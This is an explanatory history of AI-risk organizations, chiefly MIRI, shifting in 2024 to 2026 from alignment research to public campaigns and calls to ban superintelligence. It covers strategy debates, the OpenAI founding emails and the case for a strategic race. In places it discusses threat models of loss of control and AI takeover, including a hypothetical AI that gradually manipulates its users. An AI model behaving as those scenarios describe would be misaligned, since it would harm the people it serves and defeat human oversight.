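# How AI risk organizations turned to public campaigning and calls to ban superintelligence, 2024 to 2026

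## Superintelligence, its critics and their warnings before 2024

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies are trying to build it. For about two decades, the people who feared it most did technical research and talked mainly to other technical people. From 2024 they increasingly told the public and lawmakers that nobody could control such a system and that governments should prohibit anyone from developing it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and ControlAI were central to this change.

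Some definitions of superintelligence are looser. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) used the word for AI that outperforms the best human minds, while The Spectator's *The end is nigh* used it for AI that greatly surpasses humanity. A machine slightly better than the best living mathematician, lawyer and chemist would meet Semafor's definition but perhaps not The Spectator's. The difference hardly matters in a news item, but a law needs a single definition. A related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually means AI about as capable as people across most kinds of mental work, though company founders often use it for anything at or above that level.

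Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend. MIRI's founders first called this the Friendly AI problem. Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, summarized their reasoning in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), an essay disputing their case. (The Singularity Institute was MIRI's earlier name.) A system's utility function is the rule by which it scores possible outcomes. In his summary, the founders argued that a very powerful system would bring about whatever that rule scores highly. Because the things humans value are a tiny subset of what such a rule could favour, they concluded that unless somebody took great care, the rule would favour something else and the system would essentially wipe out humanity.

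Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system. People often confuse it with misalignment, but one can expect loss of control without expecting misalignment. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and later sued it, expressed such a view when he testified in court in April 2026. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he compared AI much smarter than humans to a very smart child. You can't control the child once it has grown up, he said, but you can raise it to be honest and good. On that view, an uncontrolled superintelligence might still turn out well. MIRI believes nobody knows how to instill such values in an AI.

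Public warnings about superintelligence contain one of two claims, or sometimes a confused mix of both. One is that nobody, including whoever builds it first, could control superintelligence. The other is that superintelligence would give decisive power to the first country or company to have it. A government that believes the second claim has a reason to hurry, because coming second could mean living under somebody else's power. If it instead believes that nobody could control superintelligence, it gains nothing by coming first and has a reason to want everyone stopped, itself included. Writers in 2024 and 2025 worked out this reasoning more formally. But a leader who thinks control is merely difficult, and who trusts his own engineers more than the other side's, can agree with most of the warning and still race.

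Six days after OpenAI's launch, in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander complained that everyone kept asking who would "use" a superhuman intelligence, as if it were a household appliance. If a Dr. Evil managed to use one, he wrote, the right response would be to declare victory, because any usable control over the first superintelligence was more than people had a right to expect. He thought it better to picture a race between Dr. Amoral and a Dr. Good who understands that badly designed AI could get out of control and destroy the human race. But Dr. Good is still racing, because a warning that superintelligence is hard to control, rather than impossible, leaves a conscientious builder with a reason to build it before a careless one does.

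MIRI, the oldest of the three organizations, is a small research nonprofit that was based for many years in Berkeley, California. It spent a little over $7.4 million in 2020. Its status as a tax-exempt charity limits the policy work it can do itself. The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and others founded FLI in 2014. FLI funds research and is best known for its open letters. ControlAI, a campaign group in London that began work in 2023, appeals directly to lawmakers and the public.

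### MIRI from 2000 to 2022

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. MIRI explains in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the founders assumed greater-than-human intelligence would entail greater-than-human morality, so sooner was better. When Yudkowsky later looked into alignment for the first time, he concluded that he had been completely wrong.

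MIRI dates its turn to alignment to around 2003, but the work started earlier. *Creating Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a treatise of more than 270 pages, came out in version 1.0 on 15 June 2001 as background to a set of recommendations for developing Friendly AI. The plan at that point was still to build such an AI, but more carefully. The turn therefore seems to have been more gradual than a single date suggests.

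From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI mainly built communities, especially the rationality community, a loose network of people interested in clear reasoning and in risks to humanity's survival. From 2013 it concentrated on Agent Foundations, its name for mathematical work on what it means for a system to have goals and to reason about a world that contains the system itself. Later work in this tradition includes Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the true hypothesis may not be among those the reasoner can consider.

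In 2017 MIRI made a large bet on a new approach to building AI. Engineers make modern AI systems by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's internal numbers little by little until its outputs improve. The resulting systems work, but nobody can easily read their reasoning. MIRI's leaders hoped to find entirely different foundations for an AI whose thinking would be transparent from the start, so that people could align it. They kept most of this work unpublished. At the end of 2019 they reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results.

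A year later, MIRI gave up on the project as its main effort. In *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. Some staff left, and others stayed to see what they could salvage.

That admission is narrower than it sounds when critics or campaigners repeat it, and it is weak evidence about whether alignment is possible. Soares did not know whether his team had carried out the idea badly, the subject was too hard, or the theory was flawed. He and many colleagues still had some hope for the underlying theory. But he also thought alignment researchers were working to a deadline, so slow progress was a reason to switch even if the idea was sound. They were reporting a decision about how to spend their time, on work that outsiders mostly could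 not inspect.

A commenter under MIRI's 2024 update made this point, guessing that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment and that many of them shared the same background assumptions. The commenter compared this to physicists spending decades looking for the ether before Einstein dropped it. That seems a fair objection to treating MIRI's failure as proof, but MIRI's leaders had never based their pessimism on their own project alone. In 2020 they were just as pessimistic about most of the proposals from other groups.

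They looked for a better plan in 2021 and 2022, but could not find one and wrote about why. In late 2021, Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out "through hard work alone".

### The charge that early warnings helped create the leading laboratories

By then critics, including some in MIRI's own circle, were also saying that its warnings had helped create the companies it was warning about. They argued that when ambitious technologists hear that a machine smarter than any human is possible, may come within their lifetimes and will decide the future, some will conclude that they had better build it themselves. Investors who have heard the same claims will then fund them.

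The best-known testimony comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who posted on Twitter on 3 February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. According to the text reprinted in Smoking Robot (2023), a small newsletter, Altman said that Yudkowsky had got many of "us" interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind (the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014) find money when the subject was far outside respectable discussion, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman has first-hand knowledge of OpenAI's founding but not of DeepMind's, and he was needling Yudkowsky, who had been blaming people like him for leading humanity to extinction.

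On DeepMind there is some support from elsewhere. The Spectator credits Yudkowsky with a role in introducing its founders to their first funder. An interview from 2011, which GiveWell (2011) published, shows how the alarm travelled. Tallinn told Karnofsky that the Singularity Institute had been the first group to bring the problem of Friendly AI to his attention, and that pointing it out was by far its most important contribution. He went on to invest in DeepMind as well as to co-found FLI, so one man's worry ended up paying for both a laboratory and a critic of laboratories. Tallinn also quoted Moshe Looks, whom he called Google's lead AGI developer, telling a conference in Oxford that anyone developing AI should listen to Yudkowsky, however annoying it was to admit he was right. The warnings plainly reached builders. (Google, equally plainly, already had somebody working on AGI.)

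The two camps met in person at a gathering in 2015. According to the podcast episode *The Scouts*, those present included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, as well as Yudkowsky, Soares, Musk and Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had brought the argument to a wider public. Later that year, Sutskever and Musk founded OpenAI with Altman and the engineer Greg Brockman.

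The messages OpenAI's founders exchanged at the time are better evidence than their later statements. Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's own releases made many of them public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them in order. On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was almost definitely no. If not, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm he then ran. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

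Altman's note names neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI, but it shows how a warning can turn into a plan to build. Altman assumes that a sensible person might want to stop AI, judges that nobody can, and assumes that the outcome depends on who builds it first. The last of these beliefs is the strategic-advantage message in its plainest form, and together the three give anyone who holds them a reason to start a company.

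Musk's fear of DeepMind recurs in the messages that followed. In February 2016 he wrote that the company was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, given what he called its philosophy of one mind to rule the world. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reported that Brockman and Sutskever later recalled his worry that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". When a journalist asked in April 2016 for his reaction to Mark Zuckerberg's criticism, Musk said they had created OpenAI because AI's power should be widely distributed and no one company or person should control it.

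OpenAI's founders also acted as if they were in a race from the first week. Before the launch, Musk wanted to announce a $1 billion commitment instead of $100 million, to avoid sounding hopeless beside Google and Facebook. On launch day, 11 December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to all of OpenAI's staff and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later, Musk wrote that unless OpenAI hired the best people anywhere, it would "get whipped by Deepmind".

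OpenAI's founders also read a warning about losing control of AI, and they applied it to the question of what to publish. In January 2016 a correspondent sent Musk Alexander's essay, cautioning that publishing everything might make the world less safe. Musk forwarded it, and Sutskever replied that if there was a hard takeoff, a very sudden jump in an AI's abilities, and if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, then open publication would help somebody unscrupulous. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal, but should share its science for the time being because that helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup".

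Musk now tells the story differently from Altman. He testified in 2026 that "the reason OpenAI exists" is that Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI (*Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Emirates 24|7). Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) said he has often told this anecdote, and reported his claim that he met President Obama in 2015 only to warn him about AI. As a plaintiff, Musk had an interest in presenting OpenAI as a safety project that others had corrupted, while Altman had an interest in embarrassing a critic in 2023. The emails from 2015 and 2016 are valuable because they predate both quarrels, although litigants and OpenAI chose which ones to make public.

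Money from people worried about AI risk is harder to trace. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's later blog, recalls that OpenAI first asked AI-risk charities to pay for its computing power and turned to a business model only when that failed. One person's recollection is weak evidence, but it fits with the $30 million that OpenAI received in 2017 from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020.

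The counterargument is that the laboratories would have arisen anyway. Philosophy lecturers were already teaching the idea of thinking machines, and futurists such as Ray Kurzweil had been forecasting human-level computers for years. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and other pioneers of neural networks needed no encouragement from MIRI. The video game market was funding the development of the chips that neural networks would need. As computing power got cheaper, more people could afford to try large models, and one of them would eventually have persuaded an investor. On this account, Yudkowsky's introductions sped up the founding of the laboratories, but without him other founders and funders would have met a little later.

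People who make this reply usually add that the laboratories would have been worse if cautious people had stayed out of the field, because the founders would have thought less about safety. They also argue that campaigners today could not then point to company heads who admit the danger.

The counter-argument is that technologies can be delayed. Solar power, for example, lost momentum for a couple of decades after the 1970s. Without a lab openly pursuing AGI to compete with, large firms might have spent the 2010s improving translation and advertising auctions, and nobody might have paid for a very large language model until much later. Among people close to MIRI who have debated this, guesses at the speed-up range from about six months to five years, and a few have considered a decade or more.

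They are guesses, and no archive can settle them, because there is no history without the warnings to compare with this one. The documents do establish that the warnings reached the founders, and Altman, at least, says they were decisive for him. They can't establish whether the laboratories appeared sooner as a result, or by how much. They are more informative about what the founders heard. The worry in the OpenAI correspondence is mostly about who would control AI, and a careful builder who fears a careless one has good reason to speed up. A stricter warning, that nobody could control it, would not necessarily have held these men back. Altman had a separate reason for going ahead, which was his belief that nobody could stop AI from being built, and the stricter warning does not address that belief.

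### The public warnings of 2023

Until the end of 2022, the debate over superintelligence was largely among people who knew each other. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March 2023. Three public warnings followed within about ten weeks.

FLI acted first, with an open letter in March 2023. It asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to one. FLI was asking for pacing, a deliberate slowing of frontier AI development, and the letter did not rule out superintelligence as an eventual goal. Semafor wrote two and a half years later that Silicon Valley had not heeded it. Musk signed the letter, then announced his own new AI company, xAI, that July. A voluntary pause requires each company to trust that its competitors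 will pause too, and the letter contained nothing to make that trust reasonable.

Yudkowsky thought a six-month pause was far too short. In March he also published an article in TIME titled "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". It called for what he saw as the minimum that could save humanity, an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs under an international agreement with real enforcement. The article presented the uncontrollability message without qualification and applied it to every government and company. No government adopted the proposal. MIRI says the article was TIME's most visited page for a week, and that people outside the field responded more reasonably than its staff had expected. MIRI is reporting on its own success, however, and page views measure curiosity at least as much as agreement.

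The third warning was a one-sentence statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. It called reducing the risk of human extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic (a rival that former OpenAI staff had founded in 2021) signed it, as did hundreds of scientists and other public figures, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent researchers.

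The heads of laboratories could readily sign that sentence two months after ignoring FLI's letter because it committed them to no action. It also left open where the danger comes from, so readers who feared losing control of AI and readers who feared a rival's AI could both agree with it. The sentence helped campaigners because, after May 2023, it was hard to dismiss talk of extinction as a concern only of outsiders when the people building the systems had endorsed it in writing.

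The conversation about AI in Washington changed more that year than the companies' behavior did. The Senate held a series of AI Insight Forums, and MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, took part in one. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened it with a question nobody at MIRI would have predicted in January. He asked those present for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to AI leading to a doomsday scenario, while senators and their staff took notes.

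In a poll that autumn, most of MIRI's researchers forecast how long it would take for AGI to arrive. The median forecast was nine years and the longest was 52. By the end of the year, MIRI had decided to prioritize policy and public communication over the research it had done for two decades.

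## MIRI's change of strategy in 2024

In January 2024 Malo Bourgon published the reasoning behind MIRI's new priorities. MIRI's leaders had always known that governments might agree to stop AI development, but such an agreement looked so hard to reach and enforce that they put more hope in a technical solution, despite very little technical progress. By the end of 2023 they thought an agreement was the more likely of the two, though they still considered both long shots.

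### The argument of January 2024

In MIRI's announcement, Bourgon argued that alignment research would probably not succeed soon enough. Nobody knew when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, but it might be only a few years away, and a wait of thirty years or more no longer seemed likely. People understood far less about how to align such a system than the job required. MIRI had not made much progress, and it thought most other researchers were working on side issues or choosing approaches that assumed away the hard part. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had made some of its staff more pessimistic, because it now seemed that building a dangerous AI might take few or no new ideas.

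Meanwhile, the public, and then senators, had taken talk of extinction more seriously in 2023 than MIRI expected. Bourgon took this as a sign that governments might one day agree to a halt. He wrote that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work.

There is little evidence for the political half of this comparison. MIRI had seen in 2023 that politicians were willing to listen, but that is much easier than agreeing to a halt that could deprive their country of an industry and, as many in Washington see it, a military advantage. Bourgon's partial answer was that even if politicians turned out not to be receptive, MIRI could help prepare the laws and precedents that governments would want after a serious AI disaster that fell short of extinction. That is sensible, but it makes the strategy hard to judge, since several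 years without results would be consistent with it.

Bourgon listed three objectives: policy, communications and research. The policy objective was to make it more likely that the major governments would agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood these systems far better and could keep them away from malicious or careless users. Communications mattered mainly as a means to that goal. MIRI would continue some research, including alignment work, but Bourgon expected it to get a lower priority than the other two objectives.

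MIRI wanted the halt to be temporary, and Bourgon wrote that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. Soares and Yudkowsky held the unusual view that humans should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence. They thought people should use the time to make themselves smarter first, perhaps through whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer), and then leave alignment to these smarter successors.

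Several readers of MIRI's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted this part. One pointed out that nobody can scan a brain in nearly enough detail. Another thought that even the nicest person, given superhuman powers and millions of subjective years to use them, might accidentally wipe out everyone else. The case for a halt doesn't depend on brain emulation, but under MIRI's plan, if human enhancement is decades away, the halt would have to last for decades.

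### The communications strategy of May 2024

Gretta Duleba, whom MIRI had hired to run its communications, explained the public side of the plan in late May. She wrote that the communications strategy aimed to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems, the most capable ones, worldwide. She wanted to "shatter" the Overton window, the range of policies that people can propose in public without being dismissed, rather than shift it, as campaigners often talk about doing.

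She did not expect a shutdown soon, so in the meantime she made a smaller request, asking governments and AI laboratories to install an "off-switch". She meant international controls over compute (the chips and data centers used to train AI) strong enough to halt any dangerous project, along with official procedures for using those controls quickly. The request is politically attractive because a legislator who doubts that AI will kill anyone can still agree that governments should be able to stop a dangerous project. The idea was also already close to respectable. Someone who had just come from a meeting of the UN's AI advisory body told MIRI that the body's interim report called for off switches among other emergency measures, although the rest of the report was written as if AI would not be a big deal any time soon.

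Two readers of Duleba's plan questioned whether an off switch would work. One noted that controls on compute mostly catch large training runs, whereas researchers find better algorithms through many small experiments. This reader estimated that banning training runs larger than the largest so far would less than double the time available. The other expected the early signs of trouble to be subtle, such as an AI that gradually manipulates its users. This reader predicted that the company would apologize and release a fixed version, and that no official would be alarmed enough to shut anything down.

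Duleba replied that the point about algorithms made it even more important for powerful people to understand the problem, because they could then adapt the rules as the technology changed. In the same reply, she called MIRI's proposals "an incredible longshot". Her answer is reasonable, but it means that governments need much the same persuasion for the off switch as for the shutdown. A government that doesn't see the danger will not use the switch, and may let it fall out of date.

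Duleba's main audience was policymakers and their staff. Many of them can't check claims about AI, so she also wanted to reach the people they ask for advice, particularly those with national security experience, some of whom think clearly and carefully about risk. She did not expect to convince most recognized AI experts and did not think she had to. The general public mattered too, because elected politicians want to please their voters. Most of the material would be introductory, but MIRI would keep arguing with very technical readers because they were its best advocates and the only people who could hold its reasoning to a high standard.

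Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic by staying inside the Overton window, building credibility and not risking it by sounding weird. She refused for three reasons. Many other organizations were already being diplomatic, and plenty of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public, so more candor was needed. She also thought that audiences recognize political speech and have grown numb to it. Most importantly, she believed that MIRI's request was so drastic that only the full message could motivate anybody to act on it. She accepted that some people would ignore MIRI or stop inviting it for a while.

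This kind of bluntness works only if the claim is accurate, and readers soon challenged the claim that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. A researcher who works full time on AI risk estimated that if a misaligned AI did take complete control, there would be a 20% chance of human extinction and a 50% chance that more than a billion people would die or suffer something as bad. Keeping people alive would take such an AI almost no effort, and it might do so out of slight kindness or as part of a bargain. Someone suggested warning of a violent AI takeover instead. Duleba thought that sounded like the *Terminator* films, in which humans band together to overthrow the robots, and she wanted to convey a total loss of control. Most voters would probably not care about the difference between the two warnings. But MIRI was staking its reputation on saying exactly what it believed, so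 a skeptic could undermine it by showing that the literal claim was overconfident.

Duleba divided MIRI's output into "rock" and "wave". Rock meant anything that would stay useful for years, such as a book or an explanatory website, and wave meant the interviews and social media posts that follow the news. A person might hear about MIRI on a talk show, look up its website and then follow it online. She decided to start with rock. MIRI planned a new website for newcomers, a short book for general readers (published in 2025), and a detailed online reference for the complications the book would have to omit.

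Duleba also listed work that MIRI would leave to others. It would not organize protests or other grassroots campaigns, which did not suit its strengths, although some of its staff protested as individuals. It would not build demonstrations of frightening AI capabilities, because it lacked the right skills and because Duleba thought the most worrying capabilities could not really be demonstrated until it was too late to act on them. She also did not want to make Yudkowsky more famous, because MIRI was already short of his time and energy, and she hoped to find another spokesperson.

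### Why MIRI distrusted compromise

Politicians form coalitions by conceding some things to gain others. Duleba feared that this bargaining would weaken most laws meant to prevent human extinction until they no longer worked. Many laws still do some good after being weakened. If bargaining halves a planned cut in pollution, for example, the air still gets somewhat cleaner. But if MIRI is right about superintelligence, a law that stops nine companies from building it and lets a tenth continue would only delay extinction. Duleba concluded that politicians would pass and enforce strong enough laws if and only if they understood that building misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone.

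A commenter defending MIRI's position on its January announcement gave another reason not to borrow a potential ally's message. Many people find it easier to worry about criminals or hostile states using AI than about AI acting on its own. But a campaign that won allies by warning about misuse would imply that somebody could control superintelligence, and so might encourage the race it wanted to stop.

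The case for coalitions is still strong. A critic of MIRI's communications strategy said that other groups engage in politics because nobody has found another way to get their ideas adopted. The critic added that groups predicting the end of the world and demanding radical action are common, and that most people ignore them. The critic thought MIRI should start with the public's existing concerns about AI, such as lost jobs, privacy, copyright and low-quality AI material online. Other readers feared a backlash, or a split along party lines like the one over climate change.

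One person on MIRI's side answered that slow, respectable politics suits some situations and goals better than others. They described AI risk as highly counterintuitive and not yet partisan, and said that dealing with it seemed to require unusually fast and aggressive action by several countries at once. This description is fair, but most of it could equally support caution. For example, campaigners have something to lose by making the issue partisan.

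One of the doubters explained the underlying disagreement. This person expected AI to develop more slowly than MIRI did, was less pessimistic and had more faith in forceful government action, and so thought that a strategy with more variable results was probably bad. Blunt talk makes both a political breakthrough and an embarrassing failure more likely. That gamble appeals to people who expect to die anyway, but not to those who think governments are slowly making progress. Duleba wrote in the same discussion that "we mostly just expect to die". MIRI's tone follows fairly naturally from that belief, though this doesn't show that the tone works.

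Duleba's premise seems right about compromises such as a law against AI fraud. Even a good one does not stop anyone from building superintelligence, and the legislators who passed it may feel they have dealt with AI. But her "if and only if" is too strong. Governments that fully understood the danger would still have to agree on who inspects whose data centers, who bears the cost and what happens to a country that cheats. A worldwide halt would itself be an enormous compromise, so MIRI's strategy only postpones the bargaining. Legislators might also back a ban on superintelligence for other reasons, such as protecting jobs, without ever thinking about extinction.

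In 2024, California considered a moderate AI bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. According to MIRI's June 2024 summary, it required companies to test a model before release and monitor it afterwards, but only if training the model took 10^26 operations and cost $100 million. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Being moderate was evidently not enough for the bill to become law, though a bill to shut down frontier development would very likely have failed in the legislature.

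MIRI still took part in ordinary policymaking, even though its public message was uncompromising. According to MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024), its governance researchers answered federal requests for views on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and on how agencies should buy AI. They also commented on the UN's interim report. By June they had sent comments on draft federal guidance for managing AI risk and on a framework from four senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King. In each case MIRI could at most hope to improve somebody else's compromise.

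### The dispute over giving up research

Bourgon's announcement included a dissent from Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research. She agreed that MIRI could help push for regulation in the short term, but thought that over a longer period research was what it did best, and she wanted it to hire more empirical researchers. Regulators would need sound ways to measure safety, and she wanted organizations outside the AI laboratories to help develop them. She thought the debate lacked strong technical arguments for government scientists, regulators and decision-makers in the laboratories more than philosophical arguments for the public. She also thought that persuading the laboratories and building an academic consensus was more promising than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

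Bourgon printed Thiergart's objection without answering it, but MIRI soon set up a team to do much of the regulatory research she had asked for. In April, in MIRI's first newsletter since July 2022, Stewart announced the Technical Governance Team, consisting of Thiergart and the researcher Peter Barnett. They would look for weaknesses in Responsible Scaling Policies, the voluntary rules by which some companies decide what safeguards a more capable model needs. They would also study alternative safety standards and advise policymakers. MIRI did not, however, make this work a higher priority than talking to the public.

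Wei Dai, who had argued with MIRI about its strategy since at least 2011, worried about what would happen if MIRI told everyone that alignment was extremely hard and companies then seemed to make some progress. Most people would be unable to tell whether the progress was real, and MIRI and those close to it could lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to their other warnings. Dai thought that MIRI had once been overconfident about solving alignment quickly and was probably now overconfident about how hard it was. If so, its mistakes might discredit everybody else who wanted a pause. Dai himself thought the risk justified a pause. He estimated a chance of about 50% that failed alignment would lose most of the future's value, and a chance of about 50% that most of it would be lost even if alignment succeeded.

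One reply was that MIRI should say what it believes and that people should trust it less if it turns out to be wrong. A more practical reply was that MIRI also told policymakers that alignment was unsolved, that experts did not agree on how to solve it and that most leaders in the field saw a serious chance of failing. A senator's staff can check those claims by asking around, but they can't easily check that a solution is generations away. The checkable claims would also be less embarrassing for MIRI if laboratories made good progress on alignment over a few years. But they are a weaker basis for a worldwide shutdown, since many people who accept them would rather spend more on alignment research.

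Dai's worry soon looked realistic. By the time of the communications strategy, a critic was already pointing out that chatbots basically do what people ask, unlike the genies in MIRI's old thought experiments, which granted wishes with disastrous results. MIRI's defenders replied that a chatbot is poor evidence of how a superintelligence would behave.

Matthew Barnett, who put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at 10 to 20 percent, complained more generally that MIRI researchers rarely made new predictions that anybody could check before the catastrophe. He said such confidence in an informal argument was not enough to justify shutting down a whole field. He also thought a global pause would require so much centralized power that it might increase the danger. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo answered that MIRI's theory and more optimistic ones predict the same things until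 it is basically too late, so the lack of a test counts equally against all of them. Kokotajlo seems right about the logic, but MIRI is still in an awkward position as a campaigner because politicians tend to ask for evidence they can see in advance.

Others thought MIRI was giving up on research too soon. The reader who had compared alignment to the search for the ether said that great scientists often make progress suddenly, as Newton and Einstein did. This reader thought alignment might take ten years, or much less, if more people developed their own ideas about it, but feared that the general push toward policy would leave too few people doing so. Another commenter said that MIRI had demoralized the young people who might have solved the problem. A third predicted that MIRI would fail in politics and only discourage technical research.

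A possible breakthrough is a weak argument against a halt, since a halt would give researchers more time to achieve one. It is a stronger argument about where a few unusual people should work. One defender of MIRI's position admitted they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention" if they thought someone might solve alignment in time.

In January Bourgon had written that MIRI would continue its alignment research programs, but at the end of June it parted with the Agent Foundations team, whose conceptual work was much like what these critics wanted more of. MIRI explained that Yudkowsky and Soares had grown steadily more pessimistic that such research would pay off in time. Its leaders had considered giving the team a different focus or hosting it as an independent group with its own restricted funding, but decided against both. Abram Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking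 Funding*, said more bluntly that MIRI had eliminated the team. The decision process had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and in August he was still looking for funding to continue his work.

### What MIRI had done by the end of 2024

MIRI spent much of the year hiring. In January its communications team consisted of Duleba and Rob Bensinger, who had done most of the work himself since 2014. Harlan Stewart joined in February, and the writers Joe Rogero and Mitchell Howe in late April. The governance team wanted to grow from two people to between five and eight by the end of the year. Daniel Filan joined it as a technical writer, and MIRI's *September 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced the addition of the researchers Aaron Scher and Joe Collman. By December 2025, MIRI (2025) described its work in terms of just two teams, communications and governance.

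The public saw less of this effort than MIRI had hoped. Howe reported in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* that the new website missed its planned launch dates and went online only in early 2025, in a limited form. MIRI had trouble with web developers and changed its strategy partway through, but the writing was the hardest part. The staff made many false starts as they tried to explain sometimes technical ideas with upsetting implications to people who knew much less about AI than MIRI's usual readers.

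They also disagreed about those readers. By the spring Duleba had concluded that this was a major obstacle to finishing anything. Senior staff knew many ways clever people misunderstand MIRI's arguments, while the new writers had taught difficult ideas to more ordinary audiences, and each group often doubted that the other's approach would work. A retreat in August resolved some of the disagreement. To help resolve the rest, Rogero tried services that test messages quickly, and Duleba held long conversations with people who knew varying amounts about AI. MIRI had announced a strategy of persuading the public before its staff agreed on how to do it. This is perhaps forgivable, since MIRI had mostly talked to researchers for twenty years, but it used up time that MIRI believed was short.

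Demand for interviews was also somewhat lower than in 2023. Yudkowsky appeared on *PBS News Hour* in August and debated the scientist Stephen Wolfram on a podcast in November, and other staff advised documentary makers. Howe wrote that some of the team were disappointed by how little they had published. They had expected 2024 to be a year for building capacity, and in 2025 they planned to err on the side of publishing before they were fully satisfied.

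In May a reader had asked Duleba how she would know whether the plan was working. Her main test was whether humanity survived, but she also gave MIRI's critics some signs to look for by the end of the year. She hoped new staff would be able to write for MIRI without close supervision, MIRI would publish good material much faster, people would use the new website, and allies would find MIRI's work helpful in conversations with policymakers. Failure would include producing nothing or getting bogged down in the book project. By December MIRI had avoided failure by her standards, as the book was moving along. It was still not very close to success, as the website had not appeared and the writing was still slow.

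When MIRI posted its year-end update on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader complained that it gave hardly any details of what the organization had done and asked why donors should choose it. A member of MIRI's communications team said that much of the year's energy had gone into "revving up", including a move to a larger office, and thought it reasonable for donors to wait until MIRI made a proper appeal the following year.

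MIRI could also afford to wait. MIRI (2024) expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024, near the bottom of its range for the previous five years, and to end the year with $16 million in reserve. That would last a little over two years at the $6.5 million to $7 million it expected to spend in 2025. It had spent less than planned, and the stock market had done well. But its spending forecast for 2024 may have been too low. Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2026), a page whose facts an AI model checks, cites a tax filing that gives the year's expenses as $6,508,701. Differences in accounting might explain some of the gap.

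MIRI was less sure where its future money would come from. It had planned its first formal fundraiser since 2019 but decided not to hold it. Its leaders did not know how many donors who had funded alignment research would also fund books and policy work. They thought fundraising might get easier, because the new case was simpler and less technical, but if it got harder, MIRI would have to scale back drastically. MIRI finally held the fundraiser in December 2025. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported subsequent gifts of $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. Together with the money from the fundraiser, these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

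## The competing argument that superintelligence is a strategic advantage, 2024 to 2025

Within weeks of MIRI's new communications strategy, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) gave nearly the opposite advice in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published that June. He expected superintelligence by the end of the decade. He agreed with MIRI that nobody knew how to control such a system reliably and that failure could easily be catastrophic. But he thought researchers could solve the problem, and he concluded that the United States had to build superintelligence first.

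### A lead as a source of safety

Aschenbrenner made the strategic case in a chapter called *The Free World Must Prevail*. His main comparison was the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a 20-to-30-year technological lead destroyed Iraq's army, the world's fourth largest, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, because billions of automated scientists would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He also thought the country in the lead might be able to find and disable an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy could use them.

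The Gulf War is good evidence that a lead of decades wins battles, but not that a year's lead in AI would produce weapons decades ahead, which someone would still have to test and manufacture. Aschenbrenner based that claim on his forecast of an explosion in research and robot factories. He granted that frictions could slow it down, but thought a decisive advantage would not require getting close to the physical limits.

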